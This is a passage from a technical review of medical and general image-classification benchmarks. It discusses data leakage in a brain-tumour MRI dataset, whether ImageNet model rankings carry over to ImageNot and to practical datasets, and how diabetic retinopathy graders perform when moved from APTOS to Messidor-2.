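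| Model | Four classes, official test | Four classes, copies removed | Four classes, cleaned SARTAJ | Tumour or no tumour, official test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.989 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.903 | 0.985 |
| Swin-T | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.935 | 0.989 |
| VGG-16 | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.986 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.893 | 0.984 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.982 |
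| ResNet-50 | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.830 | 0.967 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.924 | 0.965 |
| Small custom CNN | 0.589 | 0.622 | 0.491 | 0.830 |
| File metadata only | 0.652 | not tested | not tested | 0.959 |

Five of the nine networks, including a VGG from 2014 and two transformers, scored between 0.942 and 0.950 on the official test, a range of about 13 images. On the cleaned SARTAJ images the order changes, and ConvNeXt-T drops from first place to seventh. That test is not very reliable, though, because some of SARTAJ's labels are known to be wrong and several networks' scores varied widely between seeds.

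On the simpler task of detecting whether a tumour was present, the best networks scored 0.989, only 0.030 higher than metadata alone. ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 only matched the metadata score. The benchmark's useful range is therefore about 0.96 to 1, not 0.5 to 1, and a network could score in the high nineties either by recognising tumours or by recognising where a file came from.

The comparison does not show that the networks used the shortcut. They never received the metadata, because the training program decoded every file and resized every picture to the same dimensions. Vangala and colleagues argue that the source also leaves traces in the pixels, such as blurring from earlier resizing, typical brightness and the framing of the head.

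There is also some evidence that the images contain real information about tumours. In the audit, CLIP, an image-text model that had never trained on these collections, correctly distinguishes tumour from no tumour on about 94% of the test images, compared with 75% for always answering "tumour".

In a separate experiment, Vangala and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours on the set of 253 images and tested them on the Kaggle images. The small custom CNN scored 0.294, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. A network can score that low only if it has learned a misleading clue, one that goes with tumours in one collection and with their absence in the other.

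### Why a stable score does not clear the benchmark

Removing the copies hardly changed the scores. The nine networks scored 0.009 higher on average without them, and nearly all of that gain came from the three weakest. None of the other six changed by more than 0.003.

It would be natural to conclude that the copies were harmless. But removing them leaves shared patients and the source shortcut in place, and even the effect of the copies themselves is uncertain. If $s$ is the share of test images that have a copy, then for plain accuracy

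$$A_{\text{official}} - A_{\text{without copies}} = s\,(a_{\text{copies}} - a_{\text{others}})$$

where $a_{\text{copies}}$ and $a_{\text{others}}$ are the accuracies on the two groups of images. With $s = 0.2875$, a difference of −0.009 implies that the networks were about three points worse on the copies. This figure combines any gain from memorisation with any difference in difficulty. If the copied images were harder than the rest, a network could gain from having seen them and still show no advantage.

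Vangala and colleagues tried to separate memorisation from difficulty by testing CLIP and BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images. These zero-shot models classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions and need no training on the task. They cannot have memorised the copies, so any gap between their scores on the two groups should reflect difficulty alone.

| Zero-shot model | Accuracy on 460 copies | Accuracy on 1,140 other images | Gap |
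|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.891 | 0.856 | +0.035 |
| CLIP | 0.865 | 0.966 | −0.101 |

The two models give conflicting results. If CLIP's result is correct, the copies are much harder, and a trained network that does equally well on both groups has probably gained from memorisation. If BiomedCLIP's result is correct, the copies are slightly easier and there is no sign of such a gain. Vangala and colleagues report that the control failed.

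They still conclude that memorisation does not drive the scores, citing the near-zero change and a test of which pixels influenced a network's answers. They expected a network to rely less on anatomy in images it had memorised, but about 29% of the influence came from outside the brain for copied images and 28% for the others. Neither reason is strong. The failed control was needed to interpret the near-zero change, and a network could recognise a familiar scan by the shape of the brain itself.

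### A second audit finds more copies

The group of "other" images was not clean either. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) audited the same Kaggle release in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study that found a simulated quantum circuit did not improve tumour classifiers. They compared images in all eight combinations of rotation and mirroring and found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test images (79%) had a copy in the training set.

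At least 809 of the 1,140 images that the earlier audit treated as free of copies had a copy by this broader standard. Vangala and colleagues had also mirrored and slightly rotated the training pictures at random, so for their networks a mirrored copy was almost the same as the original. They were mostly comparing copies with other copies, so a near-zero difference is unsurprising even if the networks memorised a great deal.

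Duong and colleagues also traced many more images to Figshare. Of the 917 traced images in the test set, 915 came from patients who also appear in the training set. Only 87 of the 1,600 test images had neither a copy in the training set nor a patient known to appear there. On a set that small, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

They therefore pooled all the images, grouped copies of the same image and slices from the same patient, and ran cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest in rotation, without splitting any group. Accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower than in their earlier evaluation, which grouped only the copies found by a simpler search. The drop combines the effects of the extra copies and the shared patients. Some leakage probably remains, because the healthy images and some tumour images have no patient identities.

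Both audits cover one family of datasets, so their rates are weak evidence about medical image collections in general. Vangala and colleagues could trace only an eighth of the test images to a patient, and they trained every network with the same fixed procedure. They regard their figures as lower bounds, and the second audit supports this.

### Why published scores are higher

Published papers routinely report 98% or more on these tumour images, while the best network in the audit scored 95.0%. The choice of metric cannot explain the gap, because the official test has 400 images of each class, which makes balanced accuracy equal to ordinary accuracy. Several other explanations are plausible, but the audit cannot show which is correct because Vangala and colleagues did not rerun any published recipe.

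The audit's networks trained for only 12 epochs, with settings not tuned for each architecture. Published scores usually come from more tuning, and often from the best of several attempts. Some published scores are for the easier task of telling tumour from no tumour, on which six of the audit's networks also exceed 0.98.

The test images probably matter more. Duong and colleagues note that most earlier studies used the first Kaggle release, which had 7,023 images, 1,311 of them for testing. The October audit's folders hold 5,600 and 1,600 images, which matches the second release, from February 2026, although Vangala and colleagues give the old total. Asare's best classifier also reached only 95.6% on a test set of 1,600 images. Two teams with different recipes reached nearly the same limit, which suggests that it comes from the images.

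Duong and colleagues may have found the cause. In their tests, networks did poorly on 76 glioma images in the test set that came from a different source. These images make up 4.75% of the test set, so a network that misclassified all of them and no others would score 95.25%, very close to both teams' best results. No one has shown that the audited networks fail on exactly these images. If they do, their near-perfect results on the rest apply mainly to scans from sources they were trained on.

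The remaining explanation is leakage in the older results, from copies in the first release and from random splits of Figshare. The two audits cannot show how much this leakage contributed, because neither tested the same networks on both releases. Vangala and colleagues claim only that scores on these collections are not evidence that the published classifiers recognise tumours, not that the classifiers don't work.

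### Cheap checks

Researchers can find most of these problems before training a large network. A search for copies compares every test image with every training image. The first audit shows that the search should use several thresholds and a control collection known to be clean, and the second shows that it should include mirrored and rotated versions. Even after the copies are removed, the training and test sets can both contain slices of the same tumour, because those slices are different pictures.

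Splitting by patient deals with that problem. The safest procedure is the one Duong and colleagues used, which keeps all copies of an image and all images of a patient on the same side of the split. It requires patient identities, which public collections often leave out, although both audits recovered many by matching images to their original source. Where identities are missing, a team can at least say so and treat its score as an upper estimate. Where they exist, a team can also run the random-label test, which gives each person a label drawn at random. If a network beats chance on those labels, the split is leaking.

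Vangala and colleagues put the most weight on a baseline that has no access to the object, such as a classifier that reads only file metadata. It runs in minutes without special hardware. Noyan's eight-pixel baseline serves the same purpose for photographs. If such a baseline is nearly as accurate as a trained network, the benchmark cannot show that the network has learned the task. A low score does not rule out irrelevant clues, because each baseline detects only the clues in the data it reads.

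The baseline's result also depends on which images researchers test it on. In the chest X-ray collection, file metadata predicted the diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 when Vangala and colleagues trained and tested within the official training set, but only 0.496 on the official test set. A network that relied on this shortcut would therefore have done badly on the official test, but it would do well in the brain-tumour collection, where the shortcut works in both the training and test sets.

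## Whether better scores carry over to other images

A clue that predicts the label in one image collection may be useless in another, so a benchmark score matters to a hospital or a farmer only if the accuracy or the ranking of models carries over to other images. If the accuracy carries over, a model that scores 98% on the benchmark also scores about 98% elsewhere. If only the ranking does, the better of two models on the benchmark is still the better one elsewhere, however far both scores fall. A hospital that wants to know how many patients a system will misdiagnose needs the accuracy to carry over, while a researcher deciding which architecture to build on needs only the ranking.

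Accuracy usually falls on new images, as it did for the PlantVillage network on other leaf photographs and for ImageNet models on the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet from web images chosen by caption alone, and ImageNet models did significantly worse on the new version. They attribute the drop to people tending to keep stereotypical examples of a class when they look at images before accepting them, whereas choosing by caption lets in more varied ones.

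Model rankings have carried over better than scores. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". He argues that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and that the ImageNet order matches the order on many other datasets. He limits this claim to benchmarks of the ImageNet era. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models.

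### ImageNot

Most earlier tests of ImageNet's ranking of models reused some part of ImageNet, such as its classes, its source of pictures or the models trained on it. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They chose 1,000 nouns from a dictionary database, none of them ImageNet classes. For each noun, they selected 1,000 images from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned web images. They used a language model that had never trained on ImageNet to find the captions closest to the noun's definition, and nobody checked the resulting labels. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97.0% of the time.

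They then trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). They already knew how the models ranked on ImageNet, so they might have kept adjusting a model until it reached its expected rank. To prevent this, they gave every model the same number of tuning runs and widened the range of settings only if some model failed to train at all.

The nine models ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, which would happen by chance one time in 362,880. Their accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each model's accuracy by AlexNet's, the ratios matched closely across the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01.

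Whether the gains match in size depends on that choice of measure. The best model made about 65% fewer errors than AlexNet on ImageNet but only about 33% fewer on ImageNot, where so many labels are wrong that even a model that classified every image correctly could not score near 100%. The ranking of the models does not depend on the measure, and wrong labels need not change it. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group later proved that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect a single noisy label for each of many images.

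The experiment is much weaker evidence about the order of models with similar scores. When Salaudeen and Hardt blurred, cropped and otherwise altered the test images, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNetV2, the usual leader, on both datasets. When they trained each architecture from scratch on CIFAR-10 three times, the order held on average, but the error bars of most of the best models overlapped.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

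ImageNot tests architectures, because every network learns the new dataset from scratch. A user who downloads a finished network needs to know how it does on images unlike those it learned from. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied this with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. They scored each model on familiar images, from the same source as its training data, and on unfamiliar ones. After converting accuracies to the bell-curve scale that Recht and colleagues used, they found that most models fell close to a straight line:

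$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{unfamiliar}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{familiar}})$$

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the unfamiliar scores that the line accounts for.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
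| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from new camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Photographs from new camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on unfamiliar ones, but not off it. This strongly supports Hardt's view, since a model that improves on familiar images nearly always improves on unfamiliar ones too.

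Even an excellent fit does not reliably rank models with similar scores. With an $R^2$ of 0.995, the typical distance from the fitted line is $\sqrt{0.005}$, or about 7%, of the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation on unfamiliar images is 10 points, that distance is about 0.7 points, so many pairs of models that are half a point apart on familiar images would rank in the opposite order on unfamiliar ones.

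The line also does not hold in some cases, most clearly on Camelyon17, where models must detect whether small images of tissue from breast-cancer patients contain tumour. The images come from several hospitals. Among models that scored 95% on images from hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove the variation. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and heavily altering the training images reduced but did not eliminate the variation.

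Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to make the models that do better on familiar images do worse on unfamiliar ones. For a simple linear classifier, they prove a lower bound on the error on unfamiliar images in this case. Small public datasets often have both wrong labels and features irrelevant to the task.

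### From ImageNet to other tasks

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) examined whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy are also better pretrained backbones for other tasks. They tested 16 CNNs with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% on 12 datasets, including food, birds, cars and textures. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy on the new tasks correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.99 when they froze the backbone and 0.96 when they fine-tuned the whole network.

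Training the same architectures from scratch on each dataset lowered the correlation to 0.55. It was 0.86 on the larger datasets but only 0.29, which could be due to chance, on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images. Better architectures thus showed their advantage mainly on datasets with plenty of training data.

Kornblith and colleagues got their correlation of 0.99 only after training all 16 networks on ImageNet in the same way. With the developers' published versions, the correlation for frozen backbones was low and not significant. They traced this to four training choices, including dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but their effect on the other tasks was about as large as the gap between the best and worst networks. A network with a published lead of half a point on ImageNet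 may therefore be a worse backbone for other tasks. The training choices had a much smaller effect when the whole network was fine-tuned.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 of those datasets came from the web, like ImageNet itself. They chose six whose images people had gathered for a practical purpose, and fine-tuned 19 networks on each, with extensive tuning. ImageNet accuracies ran from 57% for AlexNet to 83% for a ConvNeXt. Over that whole range, better ImageNet networks did better. Among networks above 70%, most of the benefit disappeared:

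| Task | Test images | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Points gained per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 15,215 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease (APTOS) | 732 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 5,664 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 11,592 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf diseases | 4,279 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
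| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 5,400 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The correlations understate the relation because leaving out the weak models narrows the range of scores, which lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation is unchanged. The last column does not have this problem. On APTOS, models that were ten points more accurate on ImageNet scored about a tenth of a point higher.

Every network with over 60% accuracy on ImageNet scored over 98.5% on EuroSAT, and most scored over 99%, so there was almost nothing left to gain. APTOS scores still had room to improve, but newer architectures did not improve them. Fang and colleagues raised their APTOS scores with larger images, more varied alterations of the training images and extra data, and the winners of the original competition did better still.

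Fang and colleagues reproduced the strong correlation between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 accuracy with their own procedure, so the procedure does not explain the weaker correlation they found on other datasets. Neither does the number of classes or the size of the training sets or networks. They suspect that ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on web pictures much better than on images from microscopes, clinics or camera traps. This would reconcile their result with that of ImageNot, which changed the classes, labels and selection method but still used a million pictures from the web.

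Networks that did well on some of the practical tasks tended to do well on the others, but their order differed from the ImageNet order. For every dataset except EuroSAT, adding a network's average score on the other five datasets predicted its score better than ImageNet accuracy alone. The choice of metric also matters. On the melanoma images, the networks followed their ImageNet order more closely when Fang and colleagues ranked them by plain accuracy than when they used the competition's own measure.

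*BioBench* (2025) compares 46 modern networks on three ecology tasks: naming species, recognising animal behaviour in drone video and inferring traits from specimens. Among networks above 75% accuracy on ImageNet, that score no longer predicted performance on these tasks. Leading networks, including the one that *ViT-5* presents, now score well above 75%, so a small lead on ImageNet is poor evidence about how they would handle scientific images. *LOVM* (2023) reports that ranking models that learn from images and text by ImageNet accuracy also fails to capture how their order changes from one dataset to another.

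### Eye photographs from APTOS to Messidor-2

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that diabetes causes, and specialists grade it from a photograph on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Researchers often train networks on APTOS, a set of 3,662 photographs from a Kaggle competition, and some then test them on Messidor-2, which has 1,744 gradable photographs. Plain accuracy treats every wrong grade alike, so they usually report quadratic weighted kappa, a version of the kappa statistic used earlier for shared errors:

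$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{16}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of images with true grade $i$ that the model graded $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the model's grades were independent of the true ones. An error of one grade has a weight of 1/16, and an error of four grades has a weight of 1. As with ordinary kappa, a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

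Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ORDER-DR*, combined two EfficientNets into one grader. Its kappa was 0.896 on held-out APTOS images and 0.642 on Messidor-2. With a cut-off chosen on APTOS, it found 94.6% of the images that call for a referral (grade 2 or higher) in APTOS and 41.5% in Messidor-2, where it missed an average of 267 out of 457.

They tested nine other models in the same way, which shows whether the ranking stayed the same. The "balanced" versions give rare grades more weight in training, and the "ordinal" versions penalise errors more the further they are from the true grade. Four of the ten models take images of 384 by 384 pixels as input. All scores are averages over three random seeds.

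| Model | Kappa on APTOS | Kappa on Messidor-2 | APTOS rank | Messidor-2 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny, 384 pixels | 0.907 | 0.563 | 1 | 3 |
| ORDER-DR, 384 pixels | 0.896 | 0.642 | 2 | 1 |
| EfficientNet-B0, balanced, 384 pixels | 0.894 | 0.553 | 3 | 4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ordinal, 384 pixels | 0.893 | 0.573 | 4 | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.890 | 0.439 | 5 | 8 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ordinal | 0.885 | 0.493 | 6 | 7 |
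| EfficientNet-B0, balanced | 0.880 | 0.505 | 7 | 5 |
| ResNet-18, balanced | 0.875 | 0.351 | 8 | 10 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9 | 6 |
| ResNet-18, ordinal | 0.874 | 0.374 | 10 | 9 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.77, but nearly all of it comes from the four 384-pixel models leading on both datasets. The rank correlation is 0 among those four and 0.2 among the other six. Those six smaller models score within 0.016 of one another on APTOS, with a ResNet-18 in front. On Messidor-2, however, all three EfficientNets beat all three ResNets, a difference that the APTOS scores don't show.

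Two details weaken the comparison. Sheng and colleagues used each model's most probable grade on APTOS but adjusted cut-offs on Messidor-2, so some of the reshuffling may come from the change of rule. They also state that no Messidor-2 label influenced the choice of model, yet write that the final choice "emphasized three-seed mean performance and external validation consistency". If the external scores did influence the choice, 0.642 is probably a little too high, as the best of ten scores tends to be.

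The choice of metric reverses the conclusion about ORDER-DR, the paper's own model. Of the ten models, it had the highest plain accuracy on APTOS (83.5%) and the lowest on Messidor-2 (52.1%), where always answering "no retinopathy" would score 58.3%.

In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a plain EfficientNet-B0 on APTOS with four seeds and also tested it on Messidor-2. Kappa averaged 0.882 on APTOS and 0.410 on Messidor-2, and the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.009 to 0.057. The seed with the best APTOS score had the worst Messidor-2 score, and the seed with the worst APTOS score had the best. Four runs are too few to establish a reversal, but in these runs the APTOS score was a poor guide to performance on Messidor-2.

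They also looked for the causes of the drop, using the run that did best on Messidor-2:

- Copies do not explain it. Removing 33 duplicated images from the APTOS test set changed kappa only from 0.873 to 0.866.
- Preparation of the images matters. Leaving out a contrast-enhancing step on Messidor-2 that the training images had received cut kappa from 0.455 to 0.326.
- Part of the loss is a misplaced cut-off. The network gave grade 0 to 86% of the images, though only 58% deserve it. Resetting the cut-offs with Messidor-2 labels raised kappa from 0.455 to 0.583.
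- The rest is a real loss of skill. The chance that the network rates a random image needing referral above a random one that does not, called the AUC, fell from 0.984 to 0.795, and no change of cut-off can repair that.

Cut-offs set on one collection can also produce more false alarms on another. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) set the cut-offs of nine models on another collection and applied them to APTOS. Sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes found, rose from 79–85% to 89–99%, but the models also raised many more false alarms. One model found 166 of the 167 diseased eyes but also flagged 156 of the 199 healthy ones.

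A large drop on Messidor-2 is avoidable. *Instant automatic diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2019) reports AUCs of 0.988 and 0.989 on Messidor-2 for two versions of its system, and *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports 0.988 for another. The definitions of a referable eye differ somewhat between studies, but not enough to make 0.795 the highest score the images allow. Boumeshed and colleagues list the modest size and low diversity of the APTOS training set and their compact network among the likely causes of the drop, but they did not test these explanations.

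Other comparisons on eye photographs give mixed results. *DRStageNet* (2023) compared its grader with an EfficientNet on one internal and six external datasets. Its grader had a small lead on the internal dataset, 0.747 against 0.718 on a milder form of weighted kappa, and also led on five of the six external ones. *Automated analysis of diabetic retinopathy using vessel segmentation maps as inductive bias* (2022) compared five models that judge image quality. Their cross-validation kappas were within 0.026 of one another. The model with the highest kappa, 0.917, came fourth on the competition's test set with 0.677, and the model that came first on that test set had tied for last in cross-validation.

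### When an order carries over

These results fit together if we ask how large the differences between models are compared with the noise in the new setting. Suppose one method is truly better than another by $\delta$ on the new images, and each method's score varies between training runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that a single run of the better method beats a single run of the other is then about

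$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Given the spread that Boumeshed and colleagues found on Messidor-2, a model with a true lead of 0.10 in kappa would score higher 89% of the time, and one with a true lead of 0.01 would do so 55% of the time. The nine ImageNot architectures spanned 20 points of accuracy, far more than training noise, and their order held. Models within a point of each other on a small dataset, such as the leading brain-tumour networks, may not have a stable order even on that dataset, let alone on other images.

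Some findings do not fit a rule based on distance alone. Fang and colleagues' networks were up to 13 points apart on ImageNet but did about equally well on APTOS and cassava leaves. A large lead carries over only if whatever produced it also helps on the new task, and being able to tell many kinds of web photograph apart may help little with retinas. On Camelyon17, by contrast, models with the same score at familiar hospitals were up to 45 points apart at a new one. When every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the scores can therefore hide large differences between models as well as exaggerate small ones.

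*DRStageNet* is a different kind of counter-example, because a lead of only 0.029 on EyePACS persisted on most external datasets. EyePACS allows larger studies than APTOS, and a small lead can be real if there is enough data behind it. The winning model's developers ran the comparison themselves, but repeating it on six other datasets gave much better evidence than a larger lead on one would have.

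Freiesleben and Zezulka call this requirement external validity, meaning that results should hold up under relevant variations of the benchmark. People can disagree about which variations are relevant. ImageNot is a severe and appropriate test for someone designing a general image network, but it is irrelevant to a clinic, which needs results to hold up on images from another hospital's camera. *BioBench* recommends that researchers benchmark models on the applications themselves, and Fang and colleagues propose ranking networks by their average score over several practical datasets. Either approach would show whether a new architecture helps outside the web, which a gain of another tenth of a point on CIFAR-10 cannot show.
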